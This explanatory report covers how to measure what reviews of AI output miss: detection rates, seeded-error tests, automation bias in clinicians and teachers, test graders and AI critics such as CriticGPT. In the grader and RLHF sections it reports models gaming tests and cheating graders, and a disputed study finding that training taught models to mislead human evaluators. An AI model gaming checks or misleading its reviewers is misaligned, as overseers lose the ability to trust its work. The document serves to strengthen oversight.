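# How much adversarial challenge the evaluation of AI output needs, and what limits it in practice

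## What checking AI output involves, and how to count what it misses

AI systems now write emails, computer programs, clinical notes, court filings and research papers, and some of what they write is wrong. People who depend on the output usually have it checked first, by a colleague who reads the draft, a test suite that runs the program, or a second AI model that grades the answer. These checks also miss errors, so anyone who relies on one needs a way to count the errors it misses. That count also helps them decide whether a stricter check is worth the extra cost.

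### Reviewing outputs and probing systems

Checking AI output covers two jobs that people often treat as one. In a review, someone decides whether to accept an existing output. In a probe, usually called red teaming, a tester searches a whole AI system for inputs or situations in which it fails. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

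Failure counts from reviewing ordinary outputs and from red teaming measure different things. A reviewer who reads 1,000 outputs from ordinary use and correctly finds 20 faulty ones has learned that at least 2% of those outputs fail. A red team that produces 20 failures in 1,000 attempts has learned that the system can fail and how, but not how often users will run into those failures, because it chose its attempts to cause trouble. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes red teaming as "adversarial rather than population-representative". A review of ordinary outputs, however, cannot find a failure that depends on an input nobody has typed yet.

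The term "red-teaming" is often used loosely, so readers of test reports have to check what it means in each one. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises calling every kind of AI testing "red-teaming", when it is a single phase of a broader process. Official bodies have begun to distinguish the terms. A pilot by NIST (2025) treated model testing, red teaming and field testing as separate types of test, and the best-practice document on evaluations from NAAIMES (2026) excludes red-team testing from its scope.

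### What counts as a failure

A failure is an output or action that breaks a standard stated before the review began. A reviewer who sets the standard while reading can arrive at almost any count. For office work, *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers a usable standard, which counts as a defect anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure, a failing test or a fabricated citation. Lijo proposes that auditors look for defects in finished work without knowing whether the worker used AI.

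Different reviewers can find different numbers of errors even in the same material. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a five-country study by Bergman and colleagues in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written clinical notes, while a calibrated automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. We can't tell from these figures how many notes were faulty, because the clinicians may have missed errors, the automated reviewer may have objected to sound notes, or the two may have used different standards for what counts as an error.

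Omissions from an AI's output are harder to catch than errors in it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal AI, separates errors of commission from errors of omission. A lawyer can look up a fabricated citation and see that the case does not exist, but nothing in the brief shows that the AI left out a controlling precedent, so the lawyer can find the gap only by redoing the research. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, single AI reviewers caught items that the researchers had inserted into an answer key six to seven times more often than items they had removed. A law firm therefore can't infer much about how well a reviewer catches missing citations from how well it catches bad ones.

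### Counting a review of 1,000 outputs

The simplest arrangement is single-pass review, in which one reviewer or automatic grader judges an output once and nobody disputes the verdict. An automatic grader is a test suite, script or model that scores outputs without a human reading them. The main measure of any review is its detection rate, the share of actual failures that it finds (statisticians call this recall). This must be weighed against false objections, which are reported failures that are not real.

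*To Err Is Human* (2025) gives real values for both, from a test of an AI checker on published AI papers. The checker found 60.0% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted. In a separate set of 60 papers, it raised 316 objections, of which human researchers confirmed 263 (83.2%), leaving 53 false. The detection rate was harder to get because it requires knowing how many mistakes the papers contained, whereas counting false objections only requires reviewing the objections raised.

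Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty and the reviewer's detection rate is 40%. The reviewer finds and removes 20, leaving 30 among the 980 accepted. The residual failure rate, meaning the share of accepted outputs that are still faulty, is 30/980, or 3.1%. A second step that finds and removes half of the remaining 30 lowers it to 1.6%.

| Stage | Faulty outputs found | Faulty outputs left | Outputs accepted | Residual failure rate |
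|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 50 | 1,000 | 5.0% |
| First reviewer | 20 | 30 | 980 | 3.1% |
| Second step | 15 | 15 | 965 | 1.6% |

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove the general form of this count for a system that sends its least certain answers to review and releases the rest:

residual failure rate = failure rate before review × (1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − share of outputs removed)

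With the numbers above, the residual rate is 0.05 × 0.6 ÷ 0.98, or 3.1%. If only 1% of outputs were faulty to begin with, the same reviewer, with the same 40% detection rate, would leave a residual rate of only 0.6%. A low residual rate may reflect good drafts and a mediocre reviewer, so as Gulati and Wunder point out, comparisons of residual risk only make sense on the same population.

If the first reviewer also objects to 10% of the 950 sound outputs, that adds 95 false objections to the 20 correct ones, and only 17% of all objections are right. The residual rates in the table hold only if somebody checks those 95 outputs, finds nothing wrong and accepts them. An organisation that instead discarded every disputed output would lose the 95 good ones and keep 885 outputs, 30 of them faulty. Its residual rate would be 3.4%, slightly higher than if it had checked the objections.

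Only 17% of the reviewer's objections are correct, mostly because failures are rare. Sound outputs outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest rate of false objections produces more false objections than correct ones. If 200 of the 1,000 outputs were faulty, the same reviewer would raise 80 correct objections and 80 false ones, and half would be right. The checker in *To Err Is Human* worked on papers with more than four confirmed mistakes each, which helps explain how it reached 83%.

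*From Process to Evidence* objects to this kind of arithmetic for legal work. It argues that a generated document is one particular piece of writing, not a sample from a known population, so a judgment about one output does not generalise to another. The objection is fair for a single brief, because a judge cannot tell from a residual rate of 3.1% whether that brief cites a real case. But a firm deciding how to review its next thousand briefs needs the rate.

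### Why acceptance and agreement prove little

In practice, nobody tells the reviewer that 50 outputs are faulty. The organisation sees 980 acceptances and 20 catches, and it would see the same record if the batch had held 20 faulty outputs or 200, because faults that nobody notices are recorded as acceptances.

Waiting for users to complain would miss many failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had an AI model label 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The model marked 62,557 of them as failures. In 79% of those the failure was invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and a monitor that relied on overt signs would have caught just 12%. The 79% should be discounted somewhat, because in most of the conversations the user wrote only one message and so had no later chance to complain. Among longer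 conversations the invisible share was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old single-message requests to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible, although no user was there to react to the new answers.

The main support for the labels in that study is that a second AI model gave the same verdict on failure in 94% of a test sample. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers miss some of the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that three leading models from different companies, each 91–93% accurate, all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

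Organisations that investigate only what the reviewer flagged can overestimate the share of errors the reviewer catches. Medical researchers call this verification bias, and Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a worked example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A scan screens 500 patients and flags 100. Of those, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms disease in 50. Of the 400 patients with a clear scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But 50 in 75 implies about 67 ill patients among the 100 flagged, and 5 in 40 implies about 50 among the 400 with a clear scan, so the scan caught about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

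An AI reviewer will look better than it is, for the same reason, if people recheck its objections but seldom check what it accepted. Rechecking only a few acceptances is not enough either. In the medical example, the corrected detection rate is 77% if people find two missed cases among the 40, 87% if they find one, and 100% if they find none. An organisation has to audit enough accepted outputs to find several misses, or seed the material with errors so that it knows their number in advance.

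The speed of a review is no guide to its quality, because a reviewer that skips checks can look efficient. Lijo ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked short briefs against company filings. When the instructions put the drafter's error rate at a tenth of its true level, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief than it did when given the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

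### What a second step adds

Adversarial challenge is any step that gives a person or a model the job of finding what is wrong with an output. The challenger may be a critic who lists faults for whoever decides, an opponent in a debate, or a red team. In the table above, the second step found half of the 30 errors that the first reviewer had missed. A 50% detection rate measured on all errors would not justify that figure, because the first reviewer has already removed many of the easy ones.

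Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the effect for faults in computer programs. They assign each fault a difficulty, the probability that one application of a checking method misses it. One application leaves a share of faults equal to the average difficulty, and a second application of the same method reduces that share to the average of the squared difficulties. Whenever some faults are harder than others, the average of the squares exceeds the square of the average (the gap is the variance), so two rounds of the same check leave more faults than multiplying the miss rates would predict.

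Their data come from students who checked two simulated railway-signalling programs with eight known faults in each. One code check left 42.6% of the faults on average. Two code checks would leave an estimated 24.4%, against 18.1% if the checks were independent. The first check found 57% of all faults, but the second would find only 43% of those left. Functional testing after one code check would leave an estimated 18.9%, even though testing was the less effective method on its own. The sample is small, with sixteen faults and a few dozen students, and the figures for combined checks are calculated from separate groups. But as long as faults vary in difficulty, the algebra implies that two code checks will leave more faults than two independent checks would.

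For example, suppose that 25 of the 50 errors in the batch of 1,000 are easy to find, with a 70% chance of detection, and 25 are hard, with a 10% chance. The first pass finds 20 errors on average, the same 40% as before. It leaves about 7.5 easy errors and 22.5 hard ones, and an identical second pass would find only 7.5 of those 30, or 25%. The residual rate would fall only to 2.3%, not to the 1.6% in the table. To reach 1.6%, the second step has to be good at finding the errors that the first missed.

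A second review can also add more false findings than true ones. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), another round of AI review raised true findings per reviewed item from 2.64 to 3.03 and false ones from 5.23 to 8.47, or about eight new false findings for each new true one.

A high detection rate also does not guarantee better output. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one model answered questions, a reviewer accepted or rejected the answers, and the first model revised what the reviewer rejected. Models that reviewed their own work had the highest detection rate, but they rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not rise significantly. A reviewer from a different model family caught fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. It needed 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review.

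### The order of work

An organisation first has to measure the detection rate and the false objections of its existing single pass. Until it does, it cannot tell whether a second step would have 30 errors to find or 3. It can then add challenge, and should judge the addition by what it finds among outputs that the first pass accepted. Next, it has to decide when to stop, which depends on how strong a conclusion a clean result (a test or campaign that found no failure) can support. It then has to allocate reviewers' limited time to the outputs and systems where another hour is likely to prevent the most harm. Finally, it has to report the residual failure rate together with the standard, the number of outputs behind the rate and whatever nobody checked.

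## Measuring what a single pass catches

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting a known number in the outputs they read and counting how many they find. The same test shows how often they wrongly object to sound outputs.

### How to run a seeded test

Take a clinic whose doctors check AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them. The clinic first collects real drafts, in the mix of lengths and subjects the doctors normally see. Someone with more time than the doctors then compares each draft with the patient's record and sets aside any that already contain errors. Otherwise a doctor could object to an error that nobody planted, and the test would wrongly count the objection as a false alarm.

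The clinic then plants one error in each of a few drafts. For each error, it records the kind (a wrong dose, outdated advice, a missing warning), how serious it is, and what a doctor has to do to count as having caught it. The errors should resemble those the AI really makes. For an experiment on marking schoolwork, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*) designed marking mistakes with help from a panel of educators and other specialists, then checked that ChatGPT made similar ones.

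Next, the clinic mixes the seeded drafts with the sound ones. A test with many errors gives a result quickly, but doctors who keep finding mistakes may start to read more carefully than usual, so it is better to spread the errors out. If about 5% of the AI's real drafts are faulty, the clinic could seed 30 of 600 drafts and run the test over several weeks.

The doctors should have the same time, tools and interruptions as on any other day, and they should not know when a test is under way. People who expect errors tend to notice more of them. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of the participants warned that the AI made mistakes later reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of those who were not warned. The clinic can tell its doctors that it sometimes runs such tests, but not when.

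A planted error must never reach a patient. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, a tutorial on testing AI tools for patient messages, recommends a test platform isolated from live patient records. This is safer, but doctors who open a separate inbox know they are being tested. If a clinic plants errors in the live inbox instead, it needs a block that stops every draft containing one from being sent, whatever the doctor decides.

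Finally, the clinic records whether each planted error was still in the draft when the doctor sent it. Recording only whether the doctor edited the draft would miss cases where the doctor polished the wording but left a wrong dose in place.

Suppose the doctors catch 12 of the 30 planted errors. Their detection rate is 40%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 58%. If they had caught 40 out of 100, the interval would run from about 31% to 50%. These intervals assume that the errors are all different. If six doctors each judge the same five errors, they produce 30 verdicts, but the clinic learns about only five errors.

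The clinic can now estimate how many real errors its doctors miss. If the doctors catch 40% of real errors and find 20 in 1,000 ordinary drafts, then the drafts contained about 50 and the doctors missed about 30. With the wider interval, the number missed could be from about 15 to 61.

### Seeded errors and natural errors

That estimate is only right if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. A clumsily planted error may clash with the text around it, so reviewers catch it easily and the clinic overestimates their detection rate. Designers who enjoy being subtle may plant errors that are harder to find than any the AI produces, and the clinic will then underestimate the rate.

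The measured detection rate also depends on the mix of errors in the test. Suppose doctors catch 80% of wrong figures but only 20% of missing warnings. A test with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 50%. If three-quarters of the AI's real errors are missing warnings and the rest are wrong figures, the doctors' detection rate on real drafts is 35%. The clinic should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of error, and weight the rates by how common each kind is in real drafts.

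It is less clear which way the number of planted errors biases the result. Reviewers who meet many errors may become more alert, so a test with a high error rate could make them look better than they are in daily work. Similarly, automation researchers have long suspected that people stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

An organisation can avoid these problems by using natural errors, the ones the AI made by itself. A stronger reviewer, with more time and better access to the facts, rereads a random sample of the outputs that the first reviewer accepted. But the stronger reviewer also misses some errors. Suppose the first reviewer found 20 of 50 errors and the stronger one, rereading everything else, finds 24 of the remaining 30. The organisation now knows of 44 errors and believes the first reviewer caught 45% of errors, when the true figure is 40%. This method will usually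 overstate the first reviewer's catch rate, because errors that neither reviewer finds are not counted.

The two methods work best together. An audit of accepted outputs shows what kinds of error get through and how common they are. The organisation can then plant copies of those errors to measure how often reviewers catch each kind. Both methods will still miss errors that the auditors can't see.

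### How often people miss errors

Biro and colleagues ran a simulation in 2025 in which 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, describes the four: a misspelled medication name, outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) as a stomach bug.

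According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty AI-generated drafts. At least 13 missed each of the four errors, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis, so a serious mistake was no easier to catch than a minor one. Only one physician dealt with all four errors.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% of all the physicians must have edited the draft and left the error in. A clinic that counted edited drafts as checked would have badly overestimated how often its physicians caught errors. Asking the physicians would have worked no better, because 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

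The study is small, and four errors can't represent everything an AI gets wrong in a patient message. It also had no group of physicians who wrote their own replies, so it measures how well physicians check AI drafts, not whether the drafts make patients less safe.

One explanation for results like these is automation bias, the tendency to favour a suggestion because it comes from an automated system. Goulas and colleagues tested this directly by showing 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an algorithm had. A checklist showed them which of the five answers were right. In one version four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposed mark was too harsh. In the other only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposed mark was too generous. The teachers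 then gave their own marks.

The teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague only when the proposed mark was too harsh. In that case, teachers who thought the mark came from a colleague ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark on average, and those who thought it came from an algorithm ended up 1.58 points away, a raw difference of about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

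The label also accounts for a fairly small part of the problem. Teachers who believed that a colleague had proposed the 5 still finished well over a point away from the fair mark, even though they could have reached it by counting the right answers on the checklist. Much of the error seems to come from seeing any proposed mark before giving one's own. Because the checklist already pointed out the wrong answers, the experiment measured how willing teachers were to overrule a mark, not how good they were at finding errors.

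In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
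|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but warns against applying the figures to ordinary screening. The AI was simulated, its error rate of 12 in 40 was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings. The radiologists also never rated the same mammograms without a suggestion, so we can't tell from the table how many of the 12 they would have got right unaided.

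A smaller study that Sánchez reviews did make that comparison. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The AI had not suggested anything false in these cases, but the readers seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as reassurance. The researchers chose the examinations to contain many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to normal work, but a person making a single pass over AI output can evidently do worse than the same person working alone.

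Training does not necessarily solve the problem. In a randomised trial that Sánchez also covers, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a language model available. One group received model advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, while the other received advice without deliberate errors. The group given the errors reasoned less accurately. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse. The problem isn't limited to advice from machines either. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from an AI.

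### Does training on approval make errors harder to see?

Reviewers' mistakes could also affect what the AI learns. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce answers like those rated highly. If the raters sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, the model may learn to sound right even when it is wrong.

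*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this by asking people to judge answers from the same models before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, which they could consult. In the other, ten students experienced in programming had ten minutes to check a program, and could write and run their own tests.

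The researchers then looked at the questions that the models got wrong both before and after training. In the reading task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. With a second, more general training signal, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Training barely improved the models' accuracy. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort.

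This looked like good evidence that ordinary training makes errors harder to catch, until Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) went through the code and concluded, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that major bugs might explain much of the result. A longer account of their critique reports that the training setup cut the reading passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the right answer. A model can still learn to be persuasive from such examples, even though it can't learn to be right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed the bugs and used a newer model in the one setting they retested, training appeared to make the model much more accurate instead of more misleading. They did not rerun the programming task, and they call their evidence "not comprehensive" in *Do language models really learn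 to mislead humans via RLHF?*.

It is therefore unclear how much normal training on approval makes errors harder to see. But the dispute is mainly about the training, and the evaluators were already accepting between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs before it began. The reading task had only two possible answers, so an evaluator guessing at random would have accepted half of them. Three minutes with a long passage was evidently not enough for a useful check.

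### Why some reviewers do better

Other studies have more encouraging results for human review. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, ran a randomised trial with the records of 107 real patients who might have an inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each case, one with help from AMIE, an experimental medical AI system from Google. The cardiologists with AMIE could read its assessment, look at the raw scans and heart tracings, and question it in a chat window. Specialists in inherited heart disease then judged both assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used the AI. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments with AI help and 24.3% of those without, and missing content in 17.8% and 37.4% respectively.

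O'Sullivan and colleagues also write that the cardiologists "most often identified" AMIE's hallucinations (statements it had made up). The trial can't really support this claim, because nobody independently counted the hallucinations. The cardiologists reported a probably clinically significant hallucination in 6.5% of cases and no hallucination at all in 91.6%, but if a cardiologist missed a made-up finding, the case was recorded as having none. The trial therefore gives no detection rate, and its evidence for human review is the specialists' blind verdict on the finished assessments.

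That verdict is compatible with the poor results of Biro and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose an AI makes a serious error in 6% of its drafts and doctors catch only a third of these, so 4% of the messages they send still contain one. If the same doctors make serious errors in 10% of the messages they write themselves, patients are better off with the AI drafts, even with poor checking. An organisation deciding whether to use the AI therefore needs a randomised comparison of finished work, which tests whether the whole arrangement beats the alternative. To decide whether to improve the review, it also needs the detection rate, which measures how much protection the review adds.

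Human review can also remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a reduction of nearly 90%, far more than the third that Biro's physicians managed.

Several things could explain why some reviewers do so much better than others:

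- **Expertise** helps, as the radiologists show, but it is plainly not enough. Biro's reviewers were practising physicians, and they missed a child's textbook case of ketoacidosis.
- **Access to the source** lets a reviewer check a claim instead of judging how plausible it sounds. AMIE's users could open the scan and see whether a reported abnormality was there. When a cardiologist challenged one made-up finding, AMIE withdrew it. Yet the teachers in Greece also had all the information they needed, and many did not act on it.
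- **Time** sets a limit on how much checking anyone can do. Wen's evaluators had three or ten minutes. In simulations that *For the record* cites, clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit a single draft note.
- **The reviewer's own task** may matter as much as any of these. The cardiologists had to fill in a complete assessment of their own, whereas Biro's physicians started from a finished message that needed only their approval.

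Sánchez also suggests that some AI outputs are much easier to check than others. When an AI marks a spot on a scan, a doctor can look at the spot, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making it. This would also explain the results of a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians with access should have scored much higher if they could tell when the model was right. Sánchez treats the explanation as a hypothesis because the trial did not test why the model's advantage disappeared when physicians used it.

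None of these studies varied expertise, access and time separately, so they don't show which matters most. An organisation can find out for its own work by running the same seeded test under two conditions. If the clinic's doctors catch 40% of planted errors in their normal two minutes and 45% in four, longer reviews are probably not worth the extra time. If they catch 70% when the patient's record opens beside the draft, the clinic should change its software to show the two together.

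### Automatic graders

A test suite or grading script is usually a single-pass reviewer too. Unlike a doctor, it doesn't get tired, but it checks only what its developers thought to check. It can pass a faulty output or fail a sound one.

Weak tests can easily produce the first error. In one example from Wen and colleagues, a program passed every test the human evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the fuller set that came with the problem. During training, the researchers had rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The programs it learned to write were also more tangled, which made evaluators rely more on their own simple tests.

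A capable model may also find a way to satisfy the grader without doing the task. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, met this problem in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR detected cheating in some of the model's attempts. Its estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

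The 11.3-hour estimate could be too low or too high. It may be too low because it counts every detected case of cheating as a failure, when the model might have been able to do the task properly. It may be too high because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success, as it does in the other estimate. METR did not regard the June figures as robust. One scoring decision can change a result more than twentyfold, so readers need to know what the grader accepted as well as the score.

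OpenAI found the opposite error when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark in which models fix problems in real software and tests check each fix. The audit, released in February 2026, covered 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 138 problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of all its problems have tests that can reject a correct solution. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, so some passes may reflect memory more than skill. Its audit of another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, found many flawed tasks as well.

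Auditing problems that models often fail is a sensible way to find false objections, but it reveals little about faulty solutions that pass the tests. To measure both errors, an auditor needs a random sample of the outputs that passed and another of those that failed.

Suppose a grader passes 700 of 1,000 programs and fails 300. Auditors examine 100 of the passes and find 10 faulty, which implies about 70 faulty programs among all 700. They also examine 100 of the failures and find 20 sound, which implies about 60 sound programs among the 300.

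| | Actually sound | Actually faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passed | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Grader failed | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

The grader detects 240 of the 310 faulty programs, or 77%, and objects to 60 of the 690 sound ones, or 9%. It reports that 70% of the programs work, close to the true figure of 69%, because the 70 faulty programs it misses and the 60 sound ones it objects to nearly cancel out. One in ten of the programs it passes is faulty.

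Auditing only the failures or only the passes can make the score less accurate. If the auditors had checked only the failures, they would have reclassified the 60 sound programs as passes and raised the score from 70% to 76%, further from the true figure. If they had checked only the passes, they would have lowered the score to 63%.

The errors may not cancel out for the next model either. Suppose a new model writes programs that are no better but has learned to exploit weak tests, so the grader passes 140 of the 310 faulty programs instead of 70. Its score rises from 70% to 77%. An organisation that compares models therefore has to audit each one separately, because a detection rate measured on one model's mistakes may not hold for another's.

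The auditors need better means of checking than the grader has, such as a longer set of tests or time to read the program. They should also give their own verdict before they see the grader's. The teachers who saw a mark of 5 before giving their own gave marks too close to it, and an auditor who knows that a program passed could make the same mistake.

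## Adding a critic, and the cost of its false objections

A critic, whose job is to list an output's faults, can catch errors that a single reviewer misses, but it also raises false objections. How much a critic helps therefore depends on who sorts the true objections from the false ones, and how.

### How a critic works

The critic receives both the task and the output, because a program can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. It quotes the passage that may be wrong and states the fault, preferably with a way to fix it. A person or the model that wrote the output then decides which objections to accept, and the output is revised to address them.

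*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with that text. The critic quoted this check and pointed out that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass, which is a real security hole. In the same critique, it complained that the function opened files only for reading, which the task had not ruled out. A programmer who accepted both objections would have closed the hole but also changed code that worked.

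*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), on correcting AI-written video captions, requires a critique to be accurate, complete and constructive. Accuracy and completeness are hard to achieve together, because a critic that tries to report every fault will usually report some that aren't there.

### CriticGPT

The critic in the "/safedir" example was CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained from a GPT-4 model to find faults in ChatGPT's code. The CriticGPT study was the founding experiment on AI critics for everyday work, and later research still builds on its method. Its models date from 2024, so its detection rates are weak evidence of how well current critics perform.

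The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked for bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts, though they didn't enforce this strictly. This requirement made the test harder for AI critics, but CriticGPT had also trained on bugs of the same kind.

Human reviewers then looked for the bugs without AI help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. They could run the code and consult manuals. Contractors from the same pool compared four critiques of each program without knowing who had written them. They judged whether each critique included the known bug, missed anything serious, or raised trivial or invented faults.

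Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT prompted to act as a critic caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the humans writing shorter reviews, and less to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries or to the difficulty of the bugs. Some reviewers instead started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. The humans mostly filtered CriticGPT's comments, often deleting them and less often adding their own.

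The researchers also used natural errors, which a contractor had found in ChatGPT's answers. For these errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 63% of comparisons, and the team's critique to the human one in 60%. These preferences are weaker evidence than a detection rate, because raters also respond to style. And since a person had already caught all of these errors, the comparisons don't measure how well a critic finds errors that people miss.

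In another test, CriticGPT read ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating fell that much for only 6%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, and the critique may have swayed the contractor. Still, CriticGPT found hundreds of errors that a first reviewer had missed. In the other 76% of flagged answers, the contractor found no problem that serious.

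An early version of the critic made no significant difference when contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two programs for a hard competition problem, without running either. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power, since ChatGPT had made many attempts to produce the solutions and the critic wrote only one critique of each.

### Finding more faults means inventing more

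Critiques that made more claims were more likely to report a given bug, but also more likely to report an invented one. McAleese and colleagues used this to build a critic they could adjust. It generated 28 critiques of a program, and a second model predicted how highly a contractor would rate each. The system added a bonus to the predicted rating for every passage the critique quoted, then chose the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which found more real bugs and invented more false ones. The researchers did not know what size of bonus would help human reviewers most.

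Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) accepted a somewhat lower detection rate in OpenAI's later code reviewer so that it would raise fewer false objections, because programmers stop using a tool that bothers them too often (*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). Programmers changed their code after 53% of its comments on human-written changes and 46% of those on changes written entirely by AI. The share of true objections could be higher or lower than these figures, because a programmer can ignore a true objection or act on a false one.

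Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a critic's accuracy directly in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*. Their critic, the model DeepSeek-R1, found 84.4% of 64 errors planted in 100 reports. On 800 real reports it found 117 true errors, but 56.5% of its objections were right, which implies about 90 false objections, or roughly three for every four true ones.

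A second model can filter the objections before anyone sees them. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), such a filter reduced false alarms but could also remove reports of serious bugs. In the same paper, several critics together found more serious bugs but also raised more false alarms.

### When a person decides

Teams using CriticGPT did well, but a controlled experiment published later the same year was less encouraging. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review to start from. Those who had one judged most of its objections valid and found more minor faults, but they did not find additional serious faults or save time. They tended to look where the AI had pointed and not search the rest of the code, much as the British breast-screening readers seem to have taken the absence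 of a prompt as a sign that nothing was wrong. The two results are compatible if teams mainly find the faults their critic finds.

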